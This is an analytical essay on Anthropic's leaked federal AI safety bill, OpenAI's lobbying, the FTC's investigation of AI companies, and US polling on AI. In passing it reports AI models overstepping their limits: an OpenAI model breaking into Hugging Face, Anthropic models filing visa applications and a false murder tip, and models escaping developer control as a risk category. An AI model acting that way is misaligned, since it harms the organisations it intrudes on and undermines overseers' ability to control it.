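The second grievance administration officials described to Axios was Anthropic's draft AI safety bill. Politico published the confidential text on Friday 16 October, a week after Anthropic's report on the government websites. Three anonymous sources told Politico that the company had been pitching the draft to lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Politico did not report which lawmakers had seen it or whether any planned to introduce it. Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

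The draft turned the Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals Anthropic had published in June, into legal language. The company wrote at the time that governments should "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI" (Quartz, 2026). It also wanted governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models (The Next Web, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). The October draft would have created that power, but safety advocates thought the government could hardly ever use it.

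### From evaluation to court order

The process has five steps:

1. Independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department. They certify themselves, because the draft sets no standards and requires no license, as Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out.
2. The evaluators periodically examine an AI company and its frontier models. The company may pay them, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
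3. Evaluators who find an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill must report it to Commerce within 72 hours of completing their assessment.
4. If Commerce wants to stop the model, it petitions the federal district court in Washington, D.C. It has to make its own detailed case that the model is dangerous, separate from anything the evaluators have written.
5. A judge decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The judge must also consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, to users and to the public.

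No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. AI companies would have to write safety frameworks, publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, protect whistleblowers and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents.

The payment rule keeps an evaluator's fee from depending on this year's result, but the evaluator still wants the company to hire it again next year. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board that registers those auditors, sets standards for them and inspects their work. Anthropic's draft provides for registering evaluators but not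 for setting standards for them.

The 72-hour deadline is also looser than it sounds, because the 72 hours start when the assessment ends. Evaluators who noticed a serious danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently wait until the assessment ended to report it. In contrast, the European time limit for reporting data breaches starts when the company becomes aware of the breach.

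### What counts as a catastrophe

The court could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the three qualifying causes: a biological weapon, a model's escape from its developer's control, and a cyberattack.

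Axios shortened this to an incident that causes at least 50 deaths. This summary omits the injuries and financial damage, which makes the test sound harder to meet than it is. It also implies that Commerce would have to wait for people to die, though the draft is about a risk that hasn't yet materialized. Other omissions make the test sound easier to meet, because "imminent" and the list of causes are its strictest parts.

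Three invented models show how the parts work together.

The first model helps criminals write ransomware. Evaluators expect an attack within weeks that will cost hospitals $600 million and seriously injure 30 patients. A cyberattack is a listed cause and the danger is imminent, but Commerce could not get an order because both figures are below the threshold and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a court could add them together.

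The second model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and its safeguards don't work. Evaluators find that a group is already using it to do this and that thousands of people could die. This case meets every part of the test, so Commerce would have a good chance in court. Commerce's case would be much weaker if nobody had found the group. The company's lawyers could then argue that the danger was real but not imminent, since no known person was about to make the virus. Evaluators are more likely to find a dangerous ability than a plot, so a great deal depends on how a judge reads "imminent."

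The third model calculates drug doses for hospitals, and an error in it will kill 200 patients next month unless somebody turns it off. The harm is four times the threshold, but it involves neither an attack nor a loss of control over the model, so its cause isn't on the list and Commerce could not get an order here either. Read literally, the ban on action by other agencies would also prevent the Food and Drug Administration from suspending the model. The hospitals could still switch it off, and the patients' families could probably sue under state law.

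The test also sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. A 1% chance of killing a million people amounts to 10,000 deaths on average, which is far worse than the near-certain injury of 51 people. But a judge would probably find it easier to call the 51 injuries an imminent risk.

### The same numbers in California's SB 53

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote on X that the threshold came directly from California law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his post. The numbers match those in SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. That law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in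 a single incident.

SB 53's list of causes is longer than the one Politico reported from the draft. It covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. It also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Under California's SB 53, the numbers instead trigger duties to plan, disclose and report. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must send the state summaries of its assessments of risks from its internal use of models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even to one person. Developers that break their published commitments face monetary penalties, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill,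 but SB 53 does not let California ban a model.

Anthropic took the number that SB 53 uses to decide what companies must write about and used it to decide when the government may stop them. I don't think the number itself is the main problem. Halting a product is a much heavier intervention than demanding a report, so a higher bar would be reasonable, but Anthropic left the number unchanged. The draft is stricter in that it requires the risk to be "imminent", which SB 53's definition doesn't.

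An Illinois bill, SB 3444, used similar numbers. It would have shielded developers from liability when their models killed or seriously injured 100 or more people or caused over $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

### How the draft compares with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a stronger bill. According to LawAI, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a law that preempted state rules. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model helped convince her.

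The discussion draft released in June was 269 pages long, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*. It would require independent safety audits and incident reports, and preempt state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. It would also give $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

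| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Required; they certify themselves | Required; they need a license and must meet standards | Not required; large developers disclose how far they used any |
| Power to block a model | Only a federal court, on a petition from Commerce | The government can stop the deployment of risky models | None |
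| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides several, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides several | Is one of the laws that both federal bills would override |

By Hashim's account, both federal bills would override California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but leave child-safety laws in place. Anthropic's draft would go further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

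Hashim also objected that the draft could not adapt. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass a new law to tighten the rules. This is an odd choice for a company that expects AI to change drastically within a year or two. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety rules should at least "create a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time".

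Hashim preferred Anthropic's text on some points. It has good provisions on how companies protect their models, and it addresses containment failures and the risks of AI that automates AI research. Amodei and Pachocki wrote about those dangers in September.

### The backlash and Anthropic's defense

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He thought the draft would probably make it harder for a court to restrict a frontier model. That seems right about state courts, which would lose a power they now have. The effect on the federal government is less clear. Cimino wrote that the draft leaves export controls and other national security powers in place, and the administration had used export controls against Anthropic's models that summer. But Politico reported that the draft explicitly prohibits any other agency from suspending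 a model. That clause is hard to reconcile with Cimino's assurance, and companies and agencies would probably have gone to court over it.

Calvin also pointed out that the draft requires the judge to weigh the harm of blocking a model but doesn't mention the harm of leaving it on the market. A judge would hear about that harm anyway, because Commerce has to prove it to get an order, but the one-sided instruction could still matter in a close case. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.6 billion a month. If a blocked model earned a fifth of that, a month's suspension would cost the company about $1.1 billion, more than the draft's damage threshold for a catastrophe. The company could document its loss precisely, while Commerce would have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened.

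Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He agreed that the standard for using this power couldn't be so strict that nobody ever used it, but he wanted protection against abuse. Mowshowitz replied that dangerous workplaces are an ordinary risk, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He noted that the workplace law Cimino had in mind comes close to this, since an official can get a temporary order without first notifying the employer.

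Mowshowitz also worried about where Commerce would get its evidence. The government's only source of information from inside the company would probably be an evaluator the company had chosen. If the evaluator is lenient, Commerce may never learn that it has a case.

Anthropic had an obvious reason to want judges involved, because the summer's export controls had shut down two of its most advanced models after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls". Hashim read the draft as an attempt by a company that had suffered from a capricious government to protect itself. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's motives, but it doesn't make the worry about arbitrary government action unreasonable. An administration that can halt any model at will can also use that threat to punish a company it dislikes, as the August court ruling on retaliation suggests.

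Amodei later gave a different argument for involving the courts. He wrote that agencies with unlimited power over releases may approve them too easily because they don't have to follow a rigorous process, while agencies that must justify themselves to a court tend to be stricter. He has some support from earlier that year, when the administration retreated from compulsory testing after executives objected, since officials with a free hand can also be talked out of acting.

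But under the draft as Politico described it, Commerce has to justify its decision to a judge only when it wants to block a model, not when it does nothing. The discipline Amodei describes would therefore make officials more careful about blocking safe models, but not about allowing dangerous ones. To get the strictness he wants, the law would also have to make Commerce give reasons when it ignores an evaluator's warning.

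Cimino said that the threshold didn't free companies from liability and that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" it. Mowshowitz accepted that the California numbers had always been a compromise between worried people and the industry. He thought the summer's incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face, had changed what advocates could reasonably ask for.

Politico pointed out that none of the incidents companies disclosed that summer seems to have caused widespread deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch added that the dangers in the draft were rather different from the hacking by AI agents then worrying the industry. The draft could still have applied to such hacking, because Commerce could have used a minor break-in as evidence that the same model could cause a major one. But it would have had to convince a judge that the major one was imminent.

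By Monday 19 October, Cimino had promised to revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough". He wanted to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating whether a company can shut down its models. He is almost certainly the senior policy official whose retreat, according to Curi, increased distrust in Washington. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, described the company as on the defensive.

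The bill's public critics were mostly safety advocates, who wanted a stronger law. Their anger is poor evidence for Curi's broader theme that Washington was tired of talk about catastrophe, because they thought Anthropic's bill took catastrophe too lightly.

### Amodei's December statement

In early December, Amodei replied on X to a critic who doubted that Anthropic would support the rules it had called for. He wrote that the company had made mistakes with the draft and that he was ultimately responsible for them. He said it should not have presented the language as something that looked like a complete bill, and that the text was too broad on preemption. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) contains a full Chinese translation of the reply.

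He also wrote that he hadn't read the bill because Anthropic had never meant it as a serious attempt to pass a law. Some congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as legislation, and he had told his staff to go ahead. He did not consider the result even a first draft of what Congress should enact in 2027.

Amodei compared this with SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. He had spent hours a day for several weeks on the California bill, reading it repeatedly, talking to other companies and writing alternative versions. He wrote that if the federal draft had been a comparable effort, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington.

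I find it believable that Amodei hadn't read the draft, because the admission is embarrassing and he had little reason to invent it. It also makes a deliberate plan by him to weaken federal law less likely. But it doesn't fit well with what an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico about the draft in October: "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." The company recommended the text to Congress on a Friday and promised to rewrite part of it by Monday. Seven weeks later, Amodei wrote that it wasn't even a first draft. A congressional aide trying to work out Anthropic's position would have had good reason to be annoyed, which supports Curi's complaint that the company had added to the confusion.

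Amodei also learned from SB 1047 that a bill needs at least one large AI company other than Anthropic to be neutral about it. He wrote that SB 53 had been weakened for that reason, after Anthropic had worked on a stronger version. This explains why the company might habitually ask for less than it wants. That excuse was weaker by October 2026, because a Republican and a Democrat had already introduced a stronger federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic could have supported it and proposed its containment provisions, which were better, as amendments.

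FRONTIER hadn't passed either, though, and Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz were still negotiating their separate bill in the Senate. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, and some safety groups were resisting that bill because they wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. A mild proposal from the company best known for safety could have helped the senators who wanted a smaller government role. Mowshowitz had this danger in mind when he objected to Anthropic offering such a text as an "anchor".

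### Whether Anthropic reversed itself on preemption

Axios wrote that Anthropic had broadly opposed preemption before putting it in the draft, but the company's record is more conditional. In June 2025, Amodei argued in The New York Times against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws and asked Congress for transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 later that year, it wrote that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

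In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, Reuters reported in a story carried by the Miami Herald. According to Quartz, the federal law had to be at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals. The company had therefore already said it could accept preemption on that condition, and the clause in the October draft didn't reverse that principle.

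The draft did not meet the condition. Cimino said the revision would bring the language closer to the intentions of the June framework, which amounts to admitting that the first version had strayed from them. The draft would also have overridden state laws on outside evaluation, even though Anthropic wanted Massachusetts to pass that kind of law. The company had split from Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal that would make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Amodei later named Massachusetts among the states where Anthropic had promoted bills stronger than SB 53.

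Amodei wrote in December that the company's lobbying had always matched its published positions, but he conceded in the same statement that the preemption clause was an exception. Carelessness explains the clause better than a change in position does, because a company that had decided to end state rules would hardly have kept fighting for one in Massachusetts.

The clearer change of position came in December, when Amodei wrote that Anthropic would now support federal preemption mainly as a floor rather than a ceiling, along with the measures he had outlined in November. A federal floor stops states from demanding less than Congress does but lets them demand more, which a ceiling would prevent. If Congress required one evaluation a year and Massachusetts required three, the Massachusetts rule would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. In June, Anthropic had been willing to let a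 rigorous federal law replace state rules. By December, it wanted states to be free to go further in most cases, even if Congress passed such a law.

Safety advocates had asked for something like this floor, but it may make a federal law harder to pass. Cimino warned in October that some members of Congress are very reluctant to vote for any AI bill that doesn't limit what states can do, and a floor would limit states very little.

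## OpenAI's lobbying and the Federal Trade Commission's investigation

According to Curi's paraphrase of his LinkedIn comment, Alex Bores thought OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. Anthropic, by contrast, got into trouble in October for showing Congress a detailed bill.

Bores was responding to *Raising the bar for frontier AI governance*, a post by OpenAI's Chris Lehane. He had a stake in the debate because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, one of the laws that Congress might override. In the Fortune article *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, Gioino (2026) called him "OpenAI's least favorite New York politico".

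### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI had been publishing plans for a federal AI law since early June. *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on state safety laws, a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a plan for the whole government to prepare for threats from AI. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the company's blueprint appeared the same week Altman met congressional leaders.

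On 9 September, three days after Jakub Pachocki's warning, Lehane (2026) went through OpenAI's positions one at a time in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The September post is therefore a good text to check Bores's objections to OpenAI's program against, though he may have had particular wording from the later post in mind.

| Subject | What Lehane proposed in September | What he left open |
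|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Mandatory rules that depend on a model's capabilities, with common tests, independent assessments and incident reports | Which capabilities trigger the rules, what the penalties are, and who could block a model |
| Who must comply | A "handful of well-resourced laboratories", not start-ups or researchers far from the frontier | Where the line falls |
| State law | States should keep acting until Congress does, and should adopt similar safeguards | What states may do afterwards |
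| Monitoring | Developers must watch for models that violate human intent, and must show that their safeguards work | How good the monitoring has to be |
| Break-ins by models | Prompt written notice to the affected organization | Which other incidents a company must report to the federal government |
| Industry standards | Voluntary standards agreed with other frontier companies, with or without government support | A timetable |
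| International standards | Compatible ways to measure capabilities, manage risk and decide when development should slow or stop | The conditions for slowing or stopping |

### Whether the proposals are vague

The rule on break-ins would require a company to notify another organization if its model got around that organization's security controls without authorization and then materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. It would cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, but not the visa applications and the false murder tip from Anthropic's models, because those models used forms that were open to anyone. It also wouldn't cover a model that got past a login page but was stopped before it reached anything important.

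Lehane was much less definite about federal law. He wrote that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and that OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". He named no bills, and almost any safety bill could fit that description. But in September a top OpenAI executive endorsed a plan for compulsory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The plan was apparently the FRONTIER Act. If so, Bores's first objection is weak when applied to Congress, because anyone can read the bill OpenAI supported.

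The objection is strongest on slowing AI development. Lehane wrote that if companies can't meet certain safety standards without slowing the growth of capabilities, safety should come first, but he didn't say what the standards were. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* made "pacing the frontier" one of three goals, but offered detailed proposals only on cybersecurity and promised the ones on pacing "soon". On 30 November, almost twelve weeks after Lehane's September post, Altman and Greg Brockman offered what OpenAI called a starting point for shared safety standards, in *People must remain in control of the future*. They accepted that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

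OpenAI had some reason to stay general. Anthropic's bill had set a numerical threshold for catastrophe, which became the easiest part of the bill to attack. Axios had suggested a less flattering reason in April, when OpenAI was floating ideas such as a four-day workweek: companies can make sweeping proposals that they know will probably fail, and later claim that they warned Washington.

### OpenAI's record in the states

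Lehane calls the company's approach to state law "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar safety laws, the shared parts become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually writes that standard into federal law. He had already used the term in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), where he pointed to laws advancing in California, New York and Illinois.

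On its face, the September post contradicts Bores's second objection. Lehane listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and independent audits in Massachusetts as measures OpenAI had supported, and he endorsed four more California bills:

- SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks.
- AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet rules on independence and transparency.
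- SB 1119 would require age checks, parental controls and audits for companion chatbots that children use.
- AB 1864 would make companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards.

All four bills had already passed the legislature and were headed to the governor. An endorsement at that stage can help a bill get signed, but it comes too late to help it through the committees where companies usually try to weaken it. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills before, and attributed the change to the jump in capabilities.

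In August, Massachusetts lawmakers were working on what would have been the strictest state safeguards in the country, and OpenAI warned that these safeguards would cause confusion, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Less than three weeks later, Lehane listed the state's proposed audits among the things OpenAI had supported. Both statements could be true, since a company can want audits and still object to having one every four months. But Bores had accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat the audits. OpenAI's written comments to Massachusetts lawmakers, and any amendments it asked for, would be better evidence than Lehane's or Bores's summary.

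OpenAI's positions did become stricter over the year. In April it had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from liability for mass deaths. By mid-September it was asking California to toughen a law that it had "once fought", according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). Lehane's explanation, that the technology had changed, fits this timing. A simpler explanation also fits: OpenAI could see that the laws would pass anyway and preferred to be on the winning side. If OpenAI backed a strict bill early, while it could still fail, that would support Lehane's explanation over the simpler one.

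Bores, though, objected to what OpenAI "ultimately" wants, and Lehane supports state action only until Congress acts. Suppose Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents, and New York later wanted three days. Lehane wrote that harmonizing state laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place", so somebody could shorten the deadline. He didn't say whether New York could do it or only Congress.

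He did give a decent reason for wanting independent assessments at the federal level. Assessors need access to highly sensitive information about frontier models, and a single set of rules on their qualifications and security would be safer than many different ones. That supports letting the federal government decide who may examine a model, but it's a weaker argument for stopping a state from requiring more frequent examinations by the same approved assessors.

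A week after Lehane's post, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to Senate leaders. It asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and federal rules that act as a floor for state laws instead of a ceiling. OpenAI's program included versions of the first two requests, but Lehane did not commit the company to the third. The FRONTIER Act would override several state laws on frontier AI, so OpenAI's apparent support for it suggests that the company would accept a ceiling. Brockman also helps fund a super PAC that campaigns for national rules to override state ones, although the money is his own and not formally the company's.

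Bores was therefore probably right about where reverse federalism ends, at least for frontier safety. But OpenAI had publicly asked for mandatory federal rules, and his summary could leave the impression that it wants no regulation. Stan thought this request fit OpenAI's other positions because the company had wanted to write the rules itself all along.

### The complaints from Congress

Ro Khanna criticized OpenAI's conduct, telling Curi and Fried that he had at first been willing to work more with the company but that it had been "playing games". As the top Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Khanna had called the emergency hearing from which OpenAI withdrew.

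A committee's senior minority member generally can't force a witness to appear, so OpenAI was free to stay away. But backing out of public questioning looked bad in the same month that the company was asking Congress to hurry. Khanna promised to "get them once I'm chair," and a committee chair can usually issue subpoenas.

The more general complaint, that companies are little help with the details of regulation, fits Lehane's September post quite well. A bill has to specify a threshold, a penalty and a deadline, and the post specifies none of them.

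Other evidence supports OpenAI. The senior Democratic aide who praised OpenAI to Curi and Fried said it was always a phone call away. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) described OpenAI in mid-September as the strongest supporter of the bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Lehane said the company had "engaged constructively and proactively" in dozens of meetings.

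A company can attend dozens of meetings without committing to any legal text, so the number of meetings doesn't refute the complaint. The same aide said, more crudely, that companies that want the federal government to have any role eventually "have to shit or get off the pot". The aide was talking about OpenAI, Anthropic and the rest of the industry. The criticism is consistent with the praise, since someone can be honest and easy to reach but still slow to decide.

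Speaker Mike Johnson said on 28 September that "a little oversight, a little transparency" would go a long way, but he wouldn't commit to passing a law in the session after the election. Lehane had asked for one before Congress adjourned.

### What the FTC can investigate

The Federal Trade Commission could investigate AI companies without a new law. On 30 September, the day after the White House accord, it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. A spokesperson declined to say more, according to the Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The New York Post had reported the investigation first.

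The investigation comes under the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

If a company's engineers had watched its agents leave their test environment and the company then advertised that they couldn't, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case, provided customers relied on the claim. The FTC could argue unfairness if an agent broke into a hospital's billing system and exposed patients' records, because the patients had no way to protect themselves.

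The law is harder to apply to the known incidents. It's hard to identify a consumer whom the visa applications injured. The Hugging Face break-in would make a stronger case, but the FTC would still have to show substantial injury, and Amodei described the damage as small. The law also covers acts "likely to cause" such injury, so the agency doesn't have to wait for a disaster. But a court might not accept that a catastrophe is likely when even a worried insider like Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction at somewhat more than 10%.

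Frank warnings also make a deception case harder to bring, because a company that tells the public its models may escape control has not promised that they won't. An AI company that followed Curi's advice to "do less" and stopped mentioning the dangers would lose some of this protection, especially if its advertisements kept promising safety.

Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarizes an ABC News report, which noted that FTC investigations can lead to civil penalties. But the agency can usually fine a company only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order. A first case more often ends in a settlement that restricts the company's conduct for years, with fines if it breaks the terms.

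### How far the investigation has gone

The FTC opened its investigation before Amodei's call for a slowdown and the incidents on government websites, so neither prompted it, although both may have affected what the agency did next. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the investigation began in the summer. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that it predated OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. Together, these reports put the start in June or the first weeks of July.

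On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it uses to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each demand was more than 50 pages long, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. It requested documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and records of privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also covered the demands.

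The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is considering a deception case, because it could compare what the companies told customers with their incident reports. Curi's source, one person familiar with the investigation, also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify about their products.

The FTC was to send demands to outside AI organizations later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is a likely recipient. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) named it as part of the investigation. METR's records could be useful to the FTC, since an evaluator may have told a company about a fault before customers knew of it. But companies may share less with evaluators if they expect a regulator to obtain the notes.

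The investigation goes further than the FTC's September 2025 inquiry into chatbots and children, which Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) described as a way to get non-public information from the companies. States were also able to act against OpenAI without new AI laws. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued the company under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Two weeks earlier, Florida's attorney general had asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI.

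### The chairman's two jobs

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, is suspicious of the warnings. According to Walker, he said AI companies were trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors from catching up. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August and said he saw bigger competitive risks in chips, power and construction. The two remarks are compatible if he thinks that the market is competitive now and that the leading companies want rules that would make it less so.

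Lehane's plan to exempt start-ups and small developers partly answers the charge. A small company would face the expensive rules only once it came close to the frontier, which is also when it would start to threaten OpenAI. How much the rules would still protect OpenAI from competition therefore depends on the threshold, which Lehane left open.

Ferguson has also agreed with other officials that companies shouldn't release unsafe AI systems. He can hold both views, since a company might exaggerate distant dangers while neglecting present ones. But the companies could argue that he had already made up his mind, because he publicly questioned their motives before his agency demanded their documents. Anthropic would have particular reason to argue this, since a district court in August called other government actions against it retaliatory. However, it would have to explain why OpenAI, which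 wasn't part of that dispute, received a demand on the same day.

Ferguson also co-chairs the SI Force, which in October ordered companies to report incidents immediately. A company that complies gives evidence to a task force co-led by the man investigating it, so its lawyers will want to check every sentence before it reports. The government could reduce this problem by limiting the FTC's use of prompt, voluntary reports, as aviation regulators do for pilots who report their own mistakes.

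## Whether AI leaders cost politicians votes

On 3 November, ten days after Curi's article came out, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, as Quarshie (2026) reported in *Shifting demographics helped Democrats win big*. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, ending long Republican control, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Five weeks before the election, a Republican president had appeared with AI executives to celebrate a golden age.

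One would expect that result if AI leaders had become a liability, but it has plenty of other possible explanations. Americans can dislike AI without having any opinion of Altman or Amodei. They can dislike the two men for being rich or for visiting Trump rather than for anything they said about extinction. And a voter badly frightened by the warnings may still choose a senator because of grocery prices.

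### What Americans think of AI

The poll Curi cited as proof that the companies had failed to win people over came from ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. In it, 57% of adults said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October, with a margin of error of two points (WOND Radio's repost of the full article, 2026). The same people split almost evenly on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally.

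The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

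Polls on extinction give very different numbers depending on the answers they offer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Two weeks later, only 33% told Ipsos that the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction. Opinion need not have changed in between, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" and still not call the risk high.

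More people told Ipsos they saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, also thought Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humans. Many voters therefore take seriously the danger that Moreno objected to hearing about, but other dangers worry them more.

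CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll, found that Americans were optimistic about AI's scientific advances but worried about jobs, and that they wanted development slowed but not stopped. Amodei had just asked for roughly the same thing. He was closer to the average American on the pace of AI than Trump was, so it would be surprising if he cost politicians votes.

### What they think of the people who build it

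None of these findings is about Altman or Amodei specifically, so they aren't evidence that either man is unpopular. There are indirect signs that Americans distrust the industry. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which suggests that few people want the companies to set their own.

A commentary the think tank Brookings published in August traces the backlash partly to record income inequality, low taxes on technology companies, and billionaires' close relationships with politicians. It describes the backlash as more than "a communications problem", which is close to the opposite of what Senator Curtis told Axios. If the commentary is right, a better sales pitch from the executives would have done little to help politicians.

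The political damage also depends on whom people blame. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation. "We're just going to allow these companies to do whatever they want," she said (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In the same poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. A chief executive's unpopularity hurts a politician only when voters connect the two, and Trump had made that connection easy by signing an accord with the executives in public.

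### Whether the warnings turned people against AI

Opposition to data centers was already widespread before the September warnings. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten Americans opposed one in their local area, and that 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. In October, 72% told Ipsos that they opposed a new one in their community. The questions weren't identical, but the figures are so close that Pachocki, Coxon and Amodei are unlikely to have caused the opposition. In August, Semafor's *The year tech started losing* also described an anti-technology mood, reporting that voters wanted candidates who would protect the jobs, homes and time they already had.

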